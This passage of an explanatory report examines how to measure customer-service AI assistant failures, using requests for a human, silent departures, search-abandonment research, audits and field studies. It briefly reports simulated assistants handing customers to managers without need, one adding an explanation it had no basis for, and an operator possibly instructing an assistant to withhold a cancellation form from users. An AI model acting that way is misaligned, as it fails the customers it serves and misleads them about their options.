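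Examples could narrow the gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that several principles already settle many of the spec's new examples. Such examples don't help much with cases where reasonable people disagree, such as the two attempts before a transfer.

An older version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) groups three problems under "misaligned goals": actual misalignment, misunderstanding the task (as when an assistant told to clean up a desktop deletes all the files), and being misled by a third party. This makes sense in a safety document, because all three can do the same damage and can be guarded against together. People coding requests for a human need finer categories, because a shop whose assistant misunderstands people needs a different fix from one whose instructions tell the assistant to stall.

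Neither Anthropic's constitution nor OpenAI's Model Spec is evidence of what an assistant did. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match its constitution, and OpenAI admits that its models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news article that quotes this admission, adds that only real use can show how closely the models follow it. Both documents also govern only the model's conduct, so a shop that removes the "contact us" button from its website breaks neither.

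### Whether models follow the operator or the customer

Testing whether a model puts the operator or the customer first requires separate scores for following the operator's rules and meeting the customer's needs. The customer-service part of *PersonaChatBench* has both. Deng and colleagues gave 20 language models a written policy, a set of tools and 132 cases to handle, with another model playing the customers. One version of the customer was neutral, and eight had personas, such as someone who doubts his own memory or who wants a reason for everything. In each case, the persona conversations began with the same opening message and first reply as a neutral one. The researchers used fixed rules to grade whether the assistant had followed the policy, and a model judge to grade whether it had met the needs the customer expressed. Their detailed comparisons cover 14 of the models.

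In 6,632 of the 9,683 conversations with both verdicts, the assistant handled the case as the policy required. In 2,720 of those (41%), it still failed to meet a need that the benchmark treats as critical. An operator that checked only whether the assistant followed its policy would have recorded all 6,632 as successes.

The most suggestive result comes from the self-doubting customers, who asked the assistant to check a fact against the record. In the 12 cases where the policy required that check anyway, the assistants met the need in 108 of 126 scored conversations (86%). In the other 120 cases they met it in only 208 of 809 (26%), and they usually failed because they accepted the customer's own correction and moved on. The models seem to have checked when the operator required it but not when only the customer asked, although the 12 cases also differed in that the record contradicted the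 customer, so there was an error to find. The judge also could not see the results of the assistant's look-ups, and may have missed checks that the assistant made but didn't mention.

Customers who became frustrated after a refusal did better. They wanted a reason and some form of recourse, and the assistants averaged 87.9 out of 100 for meeting that need. In 68 of the 132 cases, however, the policy let the assistant offer to pass a refused case to a manager. This shows that models will usually explain a refusal when the operator allows it, but not that they will when the operator would rather they didn't.

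A direct test would run the same cancellation case with and without an instruction to keep quiet about the form, and count how often the model mentions the form. If the model mentions it nearly as often with the instruction as without, the operator can't easily turn the model against users. *PersonaChatBench* measures how often an assistant overlooks what a customer wants without being told to, which is a milder failure.

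### Hand-offs that nobody needed

The same experiment shows that a customer's questions can increase transfers. In 41 of the cases, the policy told the assistant to approve the request and also allowed it to offer a manager after a refusal. One persona got what he had requested and then asked why the problem had happened. The assistants handed 31.2% of these conversations (179 of 574) to a manager, compared with 3.8% for the neutral customer. Deng and colleagues graded 152 of the 179 transfers as wrong because the policy required the assistant to close an approved case.

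The assistant made these hand-offs in simulation, so they don't show how often real customers ask for a person. The customer's manner was not the only cause, since he also asked a question that the neutral customer did not. Three other personas that kept the conversation going had smaller increases: 21.1% for customers who wanted side effects explained, 14.1% for those who wanted options, and 11.7% for those who asked several questions at once.

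The assistants' decisions hardly changed, but how they ended the conversation did. Across all 132 cases, they made the wrong decision for 8.3% of neutral customers and for 7.7% to 11.5% of the other customers, depending on their persona.

Handing off a customer who wants an explanation might be reasonable when the assistant can't give one, but in at least one case the assistants had an explanation. The shop had removed a service from an account, and a tool result showed that this was an error. All 20 models reinstated the service correctly, but 17 then passed the customer to a manager. The other three answered from the tool result and closed the case, although one of them added an explanation it had no basis for. The judge of customer needs also gave the hand-offs lower marks. This was a failure of ability, and it would appear in a real log as a transfer without a request.

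### Coding thousands of requests

People have to build the scheme before a model can apply it. Wang and colleagues did this for their AI incidents by describing what had gone wrong in a random 200, grouping similar descriptions, and splitting a group when its incidents differed in what the user could have done. Two of them also judged independently whether each of 50 candidate incidents belonged in the study at all. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

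*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)*

Here *pₒ* is the share of cases on which the two coders agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Wang and colleagues got 0.85 for deciding which incidents to include, which is usually easier than deciding why something went wrong.

Suppose two coders at the shop read the same 200 requests and agree on 80% of them. If both use the seven codes in the proportions shown in the table, they would agree on about 18% by chance, so kappa is about 0.75. That is respectable, but the coders could still often disagree about which requests were caused by operator instructions, the code that matters most here. Each coder would give about 16 of the 200 requests that code. They could agree on only 8 of those and still agree on as many as 92% of requests overall. The shop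 should therefore report agreement for each code.

A model judge needs the same kind of check. For *EVA-Bench*, researchers at the software company ServiceNow first defined each measure and its rating scale and wrote the judge's instructions. Several models then labeled test examples, people settled the disagreements, and the researchers used the results to revise the instructions and choose the judge. The finished judges agreed with human linguists at kappas between 0.78 and 0.85 on four measures, such as whether a reply was concise. A judge that does well on these measures may still be bad at recognizing when an assistant is following an operator's instruction, particularly if the judge isn't shown the operator's instructions.

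Narrow questions make the judge's task easier. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, describe a method that turns a written policy into a short program of simple questions for small, cheap models. One of their tasks is to decide whether a customer-service assistant escalated correctly. The program asks one question about the whole conversation, "was escalation warranted?", and another about the final reply alone, "did the reply escalate?" The assistant acted correctly if the two answers match. Their test set has 286 conversations:

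| | Reply escalated | Reply did not escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation warranted | 74 (correct) | 69 (wrong) |
| Escalation not warranted | 70 (wrong) | 73 (correct) |

The near-equal numbers come from how the set was built, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-5.4 nano, the weakest of the three models used to develop the programs, was right 56% of the time when it judged the whole policy in one step and 82% of the time with the program. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the strongest, went from 69% to 95%. Splitting the question doesn't explain the whole gain, because the method also rewrote the questions over several rounds. Rewriting a single instruction, without splitting it, raised Gemini to 86% but GPT-5.4 nano only to 61%.

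The split also shows whether an assistant fails to escalate or escalates needlessly, which have different remedies. But *SCOPE*'s definition of "warranted" doesn't fit this purpose. It requires the user to raise the same unresolved problem at least three times, not counting messages with new information that changes the situation. In one of Mazza and Levi's examples, a customer asks three times for a refund on a blender that never came. His second message adds that the courier now lists it as delivered and signed for. That counts as new information, so the correct label is that escalation was not warranted. Under this rule, a single plain request for a person also wouldn't be enough to warrant escalation.

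*SCOPE* also counts a promise that a human will get in touch as escalation, whether or not anyone does. The shop can instead use its own log, which shows 300 users who asked for a human and never reached one. Those cases are the first place to look for an assistant that ignores people. The judge can then consider the possible causes one at a time, using the assistant's instructions and permissions.

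Even a good judge will be unreliable when a cause is rare. Suppose it finds 90% of the 120 requests caused by operator instructions and wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,380. It flags 108 correctly and 69 by mistake, so 39% of the 177 requests flagged as misalignment have another cause. The shop shouldn't publish 177 as a count of misalignment, but its coders could easily read all the flagged requests.

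## How to interpret users who leave without asking

When a customer asks for a human, the shop's coders have her request and the conversation before it. For the 3,200 users who left silently, they have only the conversation. Suppose three of these users were each missing a parcel, and the assistant told each of them that the courier may have left it with a neighbour. One goes next door, finds the parcel and never returns to the chat. Another has already asked the neighbours, decides the assistant is useless and gives up on the $30 she paid. The third reads the reply on a bus, gets off at her stop and forgets about the parcel until the weekend. In the log, all three conversations end with the same message from the assistant.

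Users commonly leave the last message unanswered. In *Having Lunch Now* (2025), a study of 12 people who used an AI agent to plan their days, 109 of 336 conversations (32.4%) ended that way.

The problem also arises when the staff are human. In many text-based contact centres, customers can type out their problem while they queue. Some write nothing more after a member of staff replies, either because they have already left or because the reply was all they needed. Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*, note that the timestamps look the same in both cases and that companies assume the customer was served. At 17 companies, such conversations made up between 3% and 70% of the total, with an average of 22%. The researchers read 650 of them from an American telecoms company and judged that 308 customers had left before the reply and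 342 had been served. Assuming that all 650 had been served, or that all had left, would have been wrong about half the time.

It is also hard to tell how many callers give up in phone menus. *CCA Patience*, an analysis of one call centre, reports that about 80% of callers finished in the automated system, but that it was not known how many of them had given up. One way to estimate this is to model call lengths as a mixture of two groups with different typical durations. Castellanos and colleagues cite a study that used this method and estimated abandonment in a phone menu at 17%.

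### Good abandonment in web search

Search companies used to treat a query without a click as a failure. This was reasonable when results pages offered only links, but not once they also showed weather forecasts, exchange rates and phone numbers. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) introduced the term "good abandonment" for a query where the results page met the user's need without a click or another search. Bad abandonment is when the user leaves because the results were unsatisfactory.

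Li and colleagues at Google counted a query as abandoned if the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours. They took 3,600 such queries from the United States, Japan and China, and judged from the wording alone whether an ideal results page could have answered each one. The share that such a page could or might have answered ranged from 19.0% for Japanese computer users to 54.8% for American phone users. In all three countries it was higher on phones, where opening a web page was slow and people often wanted a quick fact. These figures are upper limits, because the pages Google actually returned had a full or possible answer for 70% of the answerable phone queries and 56% of the answerable computer queries.

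The researchers could not tell from the logs whether any particular user was satisfied. One of them learned this while watching a basketball game involving a team called IUPUI. He searched for "iupui", read the university's full name on the results page and put his phone away. Under their own rules, the researchers would have assumed that anyone typing that query wanted the university's website, and would have ruled out good abandonment.

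*Leaving So Soon?* (2012) asked searchers, as they left, why they were leaving. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one in five abandonments had nothing to do with satisfaction. Interruptions may well explain some of these. *What's interrupting your search?*, a study of searching on phones, cites earlier work in which people put off a search because they had no connection or were travelling. Any scheme that sorts departures only into good and bad will misclassify such people.

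Asking everyone isn't practical, so other researchers looked for clues in what users did on the page. In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (2016), Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues gave 60 people small tasks, such as converting a measurement, and asked how satisfied they were. People who kept an answer box in view longer, relative to its size, tended to be more satisfied, and people who swiped a lot tended to be less satisfied. Total time on the page showed no relationship with satisfaction, presumably because it doesn't separate time spent reading an answer from time spent hunting for one.

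Mouse movements are not much better. In *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements*, Brückner, Arapakis and Leiva (2020) trained a model on 107 abandoned searches. Given one good and one bad abandonment, a model like theirs would rank the good one higher about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The strongest clue in the study by Williams and colleagues was reformulation, when a user rewrites a query and tries again. Its correlation with satisfaction was −0.35. Part of that correlation arose because they labelled every query before the last in a task as unsatisfactory. In a second set of queries, which outside judges labelled, the correlation was only −0.15.

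The absence of a reformulation is even less informative. Williams and colleagues tested an "optimistic" rule that counts an abandoned query as a success if the user did not rewrite it. Only 45% of the queries it counted as successes actually were in the first set, and 49% in the second. Microsoft follows much the same logic when it counts some chats that time out as "resolved implied". The best model from Williams and colleagues, which combined gestures with the history of the search, was right 75% of the time in the first set, compared with 68% for calling every abandonment bad.

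The content of a page may predict whether users left satisfied better than their behavior on it does. *Why Don't You Click* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment on good abandonment, in which users leave a results page without clicking because it already gave them what they needed. The page's content predicted good abandonment better than cursor movements and time did. The researchers also recorded the brain activity of 18 students, which improved predictions of whether an unclicked result was useful. A shop can't record its customers' brain activity, but it can read the last message its assistant sent before a customer left.

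### The 2026 study of generative search

Search engines now often put a language model's answer at the top of the page, which gives users even less reason to click. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, November 2026) describes a measure that Microsoft uses to compare versions of a search engine when neither a click nor its absence shows whether the user succeeded.

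First, trained judges looked at 3,216 search sessions, each ending after 30 minutes without activity. They saw the queries, the clicks and a video recording of each session, and at least two of them judged each item.

| | Queries with a click | Abandoned queries |
|---|---|---|
| Judged successful | 4,684 | 1,008 |
| Judged unsuccessful | 325 | 887 |
| All | 5,009 | 1,895 |
| Share judged successful | 93.5% | 53.2% |

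The researchers deliberately included extra phone sessions and sessions with several queries because these are hard to interpret, so the 53.2% is not an estimate for searches in general. The general figure could be higher, since people who search repeatedly are often struggling, or lower, since Li and colleagues found more good abandonment on phones. Even so, the table shows that in this sample, one can infer almost nothing about success from abandonment alone.

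Hwang and colleagues then trained a model to predict the judges' verdicts from behaviour that the search engine can record for every user. The model treats clicked and abandoned queries separately. For an abandoned query, it predicts success when the user spent a meaningful amount of time with the results, did not scroll down at once or scan far down the page, and did not follow up with a query that suggests a struggle. All of these count together, so a long stay on the page can point to success or failure depending on the rest. The score for a session *s*, called the Session Success Rate, is the average over its *n* queries:

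*SSRₛ = (1 ÷ n) × Σᵢ ŷᵢ*

Here *ŷᵢ* is the model's prediction for query *i*. The researchers also tried counting a session as successful if any query succeeded, or if the last one did, but the average matched the judges' assessments best.

To measure how well the model worked, they used balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to successes and failures:

*balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of successes recognised + share of failures recognised)*

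Guessing scores 0.50. The model scored 0.75 across all queries but only 0.68 on abandoned ones. This is too weak to settle what happened to a particular user. In an experiment with many thousands of users it can still be useful, as long as the model makes the same kinds of error in both groups. The change it measures is then a fixed fraction of the real one:

*measured change = (2 × balanced accuracy − 1) × real change*

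At 0.68 the fraction is 0.36, so a real rise of 10 percentage points in successful abandonment would appear as a rise of 3.6 points. An older rule for abandoned queries scored 0.45 on the same sample, which makes the fraction negative, so a real improvement would have appeared as a small decline.

The condition about errors matters because a redesigned page can change how people scroll without changing how much it helps them. Hwang and colleagues don't use the measure when a new design affects whether the search engine can record the behaviour the measure is based on, but that check would not catch every change in what the behaviour means.

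They compared the measure with the number of sessions per user in 12 randomised experiments, all chosen because sessions per user had changed significantly. The two moved in the same direction in seven experiments and in opposite directions in one, and the new measure showed no significant change in the other four. The two agreed in six of the seven experiments on how results are ranked or presented. Of the other five, which tested changes such as those to the interface or to how the company makes money, they agreed in one and disagreed in one. This is modest support, because people may return to a search engine more often when it works well or when its first answer turned out to be wrong.

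In one ranking experiment, a new model increased clicks, which would normally have counted as a clear gain, but predicted good abandonment fell and overall success did not improve significantly. In another, clicks got worse while predicted good abandonment rose. The good abandonment predictions led the team to investigate both changes further instead of launching the first and dropping the second.

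Across about 4,000 other experiments, the new measure changed significantly about 2.5 times as often as sessions per user, so Microsoft could run tests on fewer users. But a measure that changes more often is not necessarily more accurate. The judges never asked the searchers whether they had found what they wanted, so an error that the judges and the model share would not show up in these results.

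### What each check misses

A shop's chat has less scrolling to analyse than a search page, but the shop can see what its customers do later. The most natural check is whether they contact the shop again, because a customer whose parcel is still missing has a reason to come back. If the assistant tells her to wait ten days for a replacement, a check that covers only seven days will miss her return. A check that covers three months would catch it, but it would also catch customers with a new problem that looks like the old one. Some people also return after a success, for example to ask when an agreed refund will arrive.

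The re-contact rate also needs a baseline. Alibaba's rate of 43% came mostly from chats with human workers, so a similar rate for an assistant would not by itself show that it was doing badly. And re-contact is a poor measure of how people felt. Wang and colleagues found that Alibaba chats with no escalation had about the same re-contact rate as similar chats handled by humans, but were rated 0.858 points lower on a five-point scale.

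The biggest weakness of a re-contact check is that it misses everyone who gives up for good. *Some Customers Would Rather Leave Without Saying Goodbye* describes how customers of online services can cancel their accounts or ignore the company from then on. The customer who wrote off her $30 might ignore the company, and the check would then count her as a success.

Some users who leave without asking for a human later contact the company another way. A customer who leaves the chat and phones the shop an hour later appears in the chat log as someone who left without asking, and in the phone records as a new call. Matching the two records requires an identifier such as an account or order number. Even perfect matching would miss customers who ask a friend or have their bank reverse the payment.

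A follow-up question in the same conversation can be observed immediately, but it doesn't always show that the assistant failed. In *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026), many of the longer conversations between older adults and an assistant continued because it had not answered their questions, often about why it had given a particular reminder. But a customer whose refund is settled may simply ask about another order.

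*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how well a follow-up indicates failure. The study covered 194 ChatGPT conversations that college students submitted with notes on what they wanted and how it went. The students reported failure in 30.0% of the conversations with a follow-up and 12.0% of those without one. So most conversations with a follow-up succeeded, and about 9 of the 45 failures had none. The students chose which conversations to submit, so these rates may not hold for ChatGPT use in general.

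The shop can also ask customers, "Did this solve your problem?" Many won't answer, and others may be asked too soon. A customer who has just been promised a refund, for example, doesn't yet know whether it will arrive.

A human reviewer who has only the transcript can notice that the assistant answered a different question from the one the customer asked, but can't see whether the parcel was next door. Ojewale and colleagues found that most failures in their study were recognisable only with the student's note. One student sent 16 follow-up messages in a conversation that looked productive and rated it 4 out of 5, but wrote in the note that about 10% of what ChatGPT said was inaccurate. Another stopped after a long coding session because it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting".

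Reviewers need to be able to answer "cannot tell". *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) rightly treats the outcomes of all 67 of its cases as unknown, rather than reporting that nobody made a purchase. In 49 cases, the user wrote nothing relevant after receiving the advice, and in the other 18, the user didn't say whether they had bought anything.

### Auditing the silent departures

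The shop can combine these checks by drawing a random sample of silent departures and having people review each one, with the transcript, the order and payment records, and any later contact in front of them. Suppose they review 400 of the 3,200 and find that 160 users left with their problem unsolved, while the other 240 got what they needed. The estimate for the whole group is:

*160 ÷ 400 = 0.40*

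*0.40 × 3,200 = 1,280 failures*

Another random sample would give a slightly different answer. The standard error measures how much the share would typically vary from sample to sample:

*√(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 400) = 0.0245*

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side:

*0.40 ± 1.96 × 0.0245 = 0.352 to 0.448*

*0.352 × 3,200 ≈ 1,130 and 0.448 × 3,200 ≈ 1,430*

The shop can therefore report about 1,280 silent failures, with an interval of roughly 1,130 to 1,430. The interval should be slightly narrower, about 1,140 to 1,420, because the reviewers have already checked an eighth of the group. With a sample of only 100 and the same share unsolved, the interval would be about 970 to 1,590.

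Some of the 160 were interrupted, like the woman on the bus. They count as assistant failures because the definition applies regardless of cause, but the reviewers should mark them separately if they can, since a better assistant might not have helped.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the reviewers had counted 30 doubtful cases as helped when those users had left with nothing, the estimate would rise to 1,520, outside the interval. Such mistakes are likely. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the first two judges of an abandoned search agreed on whether the user was satisfied only 73% of the time. Two people should independently review at least part of the shop's sample, and the shop should publish the number of doubtful cases.

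The sample also has to be random, or the shop has to correct for how it chose the conversations. Suppose 800 of the silent departures followed long conversations, of which 70% were unsolved, and 2,400 followed short ones, of which 30% were unsolved. If the shop reviewed 200 of each, it would find 140 + 60 = 200 failures in 400 conversations and might wrongly report 50%. Weighting each group by its real size gives the right answer:

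*0.70 × 800 + 0.30 × 2,400 = 1,280*

Hwang and colleagues say that their own figures would need this kind of weighting before anyone could apply them to search as a whole.

Reviewing 400 conversations every month is expensive, so the shop may prefer to train a model on the first batch. Castellanos and colleagues did this with their telecoms conversations. In testing, their model caught 85% of the customers who had left but also wrongly flagged 24% of those who had been served. With the same error rates, a model would flag 1,549 of the shop's 3,200 silent departures (48.4%) as failures. The shop can correct for this if it knows the error rates:

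*real share = (0.484 − 0.24) ÷ (0.85 − 0.24) = 0.40*

Castellanos and colleagues did not correct their model's count in this way. The model flagged 51.8% of the uncertain conversations, compared with 47.4% in the sample they had read, so their estimate that 17.7% of all customers abandoned the queue may be about a percentage point too high. The estimate is still far above the 5.1% the company had been reporting.

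The audit narrows the range of possible resolution rates for the shop. The rate is 48% if the shop counts only confirmed solutions, and 80% if it also counts every silent departure as a success. Adding the estimated 1,920 silent successes to the 4,800 confirmed ones gives an estimate of 67%, with an interval of about 66% to 69%.

The audit also shows that the shop would miss many failures by looking only at requests for a human. The coders attributed 1,020 of the 1,500 requests to causes that count as assistant failures, compared with 1,280 failures among people who left without asking. Those 1,280 make up 56% of all failures, leaving aside the 500 transfers that nobody asked for. Even if all 1,500 requests were failures, the share would be 46%.

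## How well the signal tracks failure in field studies

The shop can work out how often a failure leads to a request once it fills two gaps in its figures. First, it has left out the 500 users whom the assistant transferred without a request. Suppose 400 of them had an unsolved problem and the other 100 already had their answer, like the simulated customers whom models passed to a manager after approving their claims. Second, the shop has accepted its 4,800 confirmed resolutions without checking them. Suppose payment records show that 240 of them were wrong, for example because a customer wrote "great, thanks" for a refund that the shop never issued.

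The 1,500 requests include 1,050 failures. These are the 1,020 whose causes count as assistant failures, plus 30 from users who preferred a person but had already described their problem. The other 450 requests came from users who had not yet described a problem or who hoped that a person would bend a rule. The audit's estimate of 1,280 failures among the silent leavers completes the total:

*1,050 + 400 + 1,280 + 240 = 2,970*

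| | Assistant failed | Assistant did not fail | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asked for a human | 1,050 | 450 | 1,500 |
| User did not ask | 1,920 | 6,580 | 8,500 |
| All | 2,970 | 7,030 | 10,000 |

A request for a human is a fairly good sign of failure in this log, with a precision of 70% (1,050 of 1,500 requests). The assistant failed 23% of the users who did not ask for one. But the signal's sensitivity, the share of failures that lead to a request, is only 35% (1,050 of 2,970), or between 34% and 37% given the audit's margin of error.

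If the detection software finds only 80% of requests, the shop sees 840 of the 1,050 requests that mark a failure, or 28% of all failures.

The request rate depends on how often the assistant fails and on how users behave in each case:

*R = F·a + (1 − F)·b*

Here *R* is the request rate and *F* is the failure rate. The chance that a user asks for a human is *a* when the assistant fails and *b* when it does not, so *a* is the same number as the sensitivity. For the shop:

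*F = 2,970 ÷ 10,000 = 0.297*

*a = 1,050 ÷ 2,970 = 0.354*

*b = 450 ÷ 7,030 = 0.064*

*R = 0.297 × 0.354 + 0.703 × 0.064 = 0.105 + 0.045 = 0.15*

A manager who treats a change in the request rate as a change in failures is assuming that *a* and *b* stay the same. If they do, a fall of 10 percentage points in the failure rate lowers the request rate by 2.9 points, and the manager can work backwards:

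*F = (R − b) ÷ (a − b)*

If they don't, this formula gives the wrong answer. Suppose customers hear that the queue for staff is long, and *a* drops to 0.25. The request rate falls to 11.9%, and the formula gives a failure rate of 19%, although the true rate is still 30%.

Even when *a* and *b* stay the same, the signal becomes less precise as an assistant improves, because a larger share of requests comes from users it has not failed. If the shop cut its failure rate to 10%, the request rate would be 9.3%, and only 38% of requests would come from users the assistant had failed.

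To measure *a* and *b* in real service, researchers need to know for every conversation whether the user asked for a human and whether the assistant failed. Each of the main field studies has only part of this data.

### Do failures make people ask?

The most direct evidence comes from a large telecoms company that replaced its traditional phone menu with a voice-based AI system. *Voice-based AI in call center customer service* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used difference-in-differences to study the switch. This method compares the change where a new system arrived with the change over the same period where it did not, so that a bad month for the whole company isn't mistaken for an effect of the system. The study found that when the AI failed to recognise what callers said, both demand for human service and complaints rose.

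This is good evidence that *a* is larger than *b* for one kind of failure. The complaints strengthen it because they suggest that these callers were unhappy with the service and had not simply wanted a person from the start. But recognition failures were not randomly assigned. Callers with complicated requests may be harder for the system to understand and also more inclined to want a person, in which case some of them would have asked for one anyway.

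Newer voice systems still have this problem. *VAmoS Part Deux* tested nine of them in 2026, and the best completed 44.7% of simulated calls and the worst 22.7%. Across all nine, completion was 38.7% with clean audio and 8.6% with a television on. Some of that drop may be because the researchers ran some systems without noise reduction. Street noise made no difference. Two companies using the same assistant could therefore see different numbers of requests for a human, with more at the one whose customers call with a television on than at the one whose customers call from the street.

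The telecoms study's overall results fit less well with using the request rate as a failure rate. After the AI system arrived, demand for human service rose for a while, but complaints fell and stayed lower. If complaints reflect service quality, the service was improving while more people were asking for a human.

This is consistent with the equation. If the shop's failure rate fell from 29.7% to 25% while a new button raised *a* to 0.5, the request rate would rise from 15% to 17.3%. Something similar may have happened at the telecoms company, because saying "agent" takes less effort than finding the right key in a menu. Complaints may also have fallen because more callers reached a person, but that can't fully explain the fall, which outlasted the rise in demand.

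A 2020 version of the study, *Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service*, reported no significant rise in demand for human service. The effect of recognition failures appears in both versions, so it is the safer finding to rely on.

### Do requests fall when the service improves?

Another way to test the signal is to improve a service and see whether people ask for a human less often. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, used data from 5,172 customer-support workers at a large software company and its contractors. The company gave the workers an AI tool in stages, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who were still waiting. The tool read each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore.

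These customers were already talking to a person, and the requests counted were for a manager. The comparison is useful because nobody was asking to get away from a machine. The researchers counted requests partly because they had no record of who reached a manager, and partly because they considered requests the better measure of how much customers trusted the worker's competence or authority.

Before the tool arrived, customers asked for a manager in about 6% of chats. With the tool, requests fell by almost 25%, which would bring the rate to roughly 4.5%. The fall seems to have been largest for less skilled and less experienced workers, although these estimates are noisy. As we would expect if requests track failures, these workers also improved most at their jobs, resolving about 30% more issues per hour, compared with 15% for the workforce as a whole.

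It is less clear that fewer failures explain the whole fall. If *a* and *b* had stayed the same, the failure rate would have had to fall by at least the same fraction as the request rate, about a quarter, and by more if some customers asked for a manager without a failure. In the shop, for example, failures would have to fall by 44% for better service alone to cut requests by a quarter.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the rise in the share of chats resolved as small. The rest of the gain in issues resolved per hour came from shorter chats and from handling more of them at once. Whether a small rise is enough depends on how many chats had been failing. If one in five had been failing, the share resolved would have had to rise by at least five percentage points.

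The tool may also have made customers less likely to ask for a manager after a failure. Its designers wanted it to favour empathetic replies, and customers' messages became more positive, by 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1, or half a standard deviation. A customer whose problem is unsolved may accept a kind, fluent refusal but demand a manager after a curt one. Language models are good at writing kind, fluent refusals, so the same thing could easily happen when an assistant talks to customers directly.

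### Failures that nobody flags

Neither study shows how many failures occurred without a request for a human. The Taobao data come closer because they include outcomes for chats in which nothing seemed to go wrong. The chats come from a randomised experiment that ran from 15 to 31 August 2024, and a different team, Wang and colleagues, published the results in May 2026.

The experiment covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly chose 302 workers to supervise an AI assistant on standard problems while handling all other chats themselves. The remaining 345 handled all their chats without it. Only 39,432 of the chats involved standard problems that the assistant could take.

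To see how different kinds of trouble turned out, the researchers paired each of 11,069 chats that the assistant had handled with one that a worker had handled without the assistant. They matched the pairs on the type of problem, the customer's and the worker's history, and how upset and urgent the customer's first message sounded. Ratings are out of five, and re-contact is counted within seven days.

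| What happened in the assistant's chat | Chats | Difference in rating | Difference in re-contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a problem beyond the assistant | 4,879 | −0.007 (not significant) | +0.4 points (not significant) |
| Software flagged frustration or doubt | 954 | −0.928 | +6.0 points |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 1,362 | −0.524 | −3.2 points (borderline) |
| No escalation | 3,874 | −0.858 | −0.6 points (not significant) |

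None of these groups consists of customers who asked for a human, because software or supervisors started every escalation. Some customers may have thought they were already talking to a human, since the assistant did work that human staff had done until then. Wang and colleagues mention that frustrated customers could come to doubt who was serving them. The experiment therefore can't provide *a* or *b*, but it can show whether other signs of trouble are associated with worse outcomes, and how much dissatisfaction occurs without those signs.

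Frustration flags are associated with worse outcomes, but their link to unsolved problems is modest. The re-contact rate was 6 percentage points higher than in similar chats handled by humans (95% interval about 2 to 10 points), a small difference compared with the usual rate of 43%.

That figure also understates how often the assistant had failed, because by then a worker had taken over and had a chance to put things right. When the problem was beyond the assistant, customers rated the chats the same as human-handled ones and came back no more often. The only visible difference was that these chats took about a fifth longer. An operator that judged its assistant by ratings and re-contact would see nothing wrong in this group, the largest of the four.

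The chats with no escalation are the experiment's closest match to users who never ask for a human. Ratings fell almost as much in these chats as in those that software had flagged for frustration. The difference was 0.07 points, well within the margin of error, so the two groups could not be told apart by ratings alone.

Their re-contact rates do differ, by about 6.6 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the low ratings in the unflagged chats probably reflect the assistant's manner rather than unsolved problems, because customers returned no more often than after talking to a person. The assistant's chats were also about half as long. (The paper says 64.6% shorter, but that treats a difference in logarithms as a percentage. The correct figure is about 48%.) The researchers' explanation is plausible, and a brusque chat that gets a customer her refund does not count as a failure. But customers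 who gave up would not have returned either, so the unflagged group could still contain many failures.

The ratings call for caution for two reasons. Customers rated only 17% of all the chats in the experiment, and upset customers seem to have been more likely to give a rating, which Vonage warns is a problem with surveys in general. In the comparison for frustration, which includes the matched human-handled chats, customers rated 23% of chats. If they rated the human-handled half at the usual 17%, they must have rated about 30% of the chats flagged for frustration.

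The other reason is that the researchers matched chats on the first message, which can't show who would later have lost patience with a human worker too. The group flagged for frustration contains only chats that went badly, while the human-handled chats it was compared with mostly had not. Some of the 0.928 gap therefore comes from this selection. For the unflagged chats, selection should raise the ratings, because that group leaves out every chat in which anyone noticed trouble. Their low ratings are more striking as a result.

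The randomised comparison avoids this problem because it includes every chat of the standard kind, however it went. Workers who had the assistant received ratings 0.412 points lower on these chats. Re-contact was 2.3 points higher, with an interval of about −0.6 to +5.2 points. When the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The assistant may therefore have left somewhat more problems unsolved overall, but we can't tell how many from ratings and re-contact.

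As early as the 1990s, AT&T researchers found failures that nobody had flagged. *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues, 2011) describes trials of How May I Help You, a phone system that opened each call with that question and tried to do what the caller wanted. A staff member monitored every call and could take over. About a third of the 4,692 calls went wrong in one of three ways: the caller hung up, the staff member took over, or the system completed the wrong task, such as placing a phone call for someone who wanted to know the size of a bill.

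The researchers set aside 867 calls for testing, of which 285 went wrong. In 73 of those, the caller hung up, and in 104, the person monitoring the call took over. In the other 108 (38%), the system did the wrong thing, but the caller stayed to the end and the monitor did not step in. These shares don't apply to current assistants, which understand far more, but many failures got past someone whose job was to catch them.

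The field evidence supports reviewing a conversation when the user asks for a human. It doesn't provide values of *a* and *b* that other operators could use, because both depend on the service. To turn its request rate into a failure rate, an operator has to audit conversations in which users didn't ask for a human, as the shop did.

### How late the signal comes

Users have to notice that the assistant has failed before they ask for a human because of it. The customer with the missing parcel asked for one at turn three, but a reader could have seen the problem at turn two, when the assistant sent her the same tracking link again.

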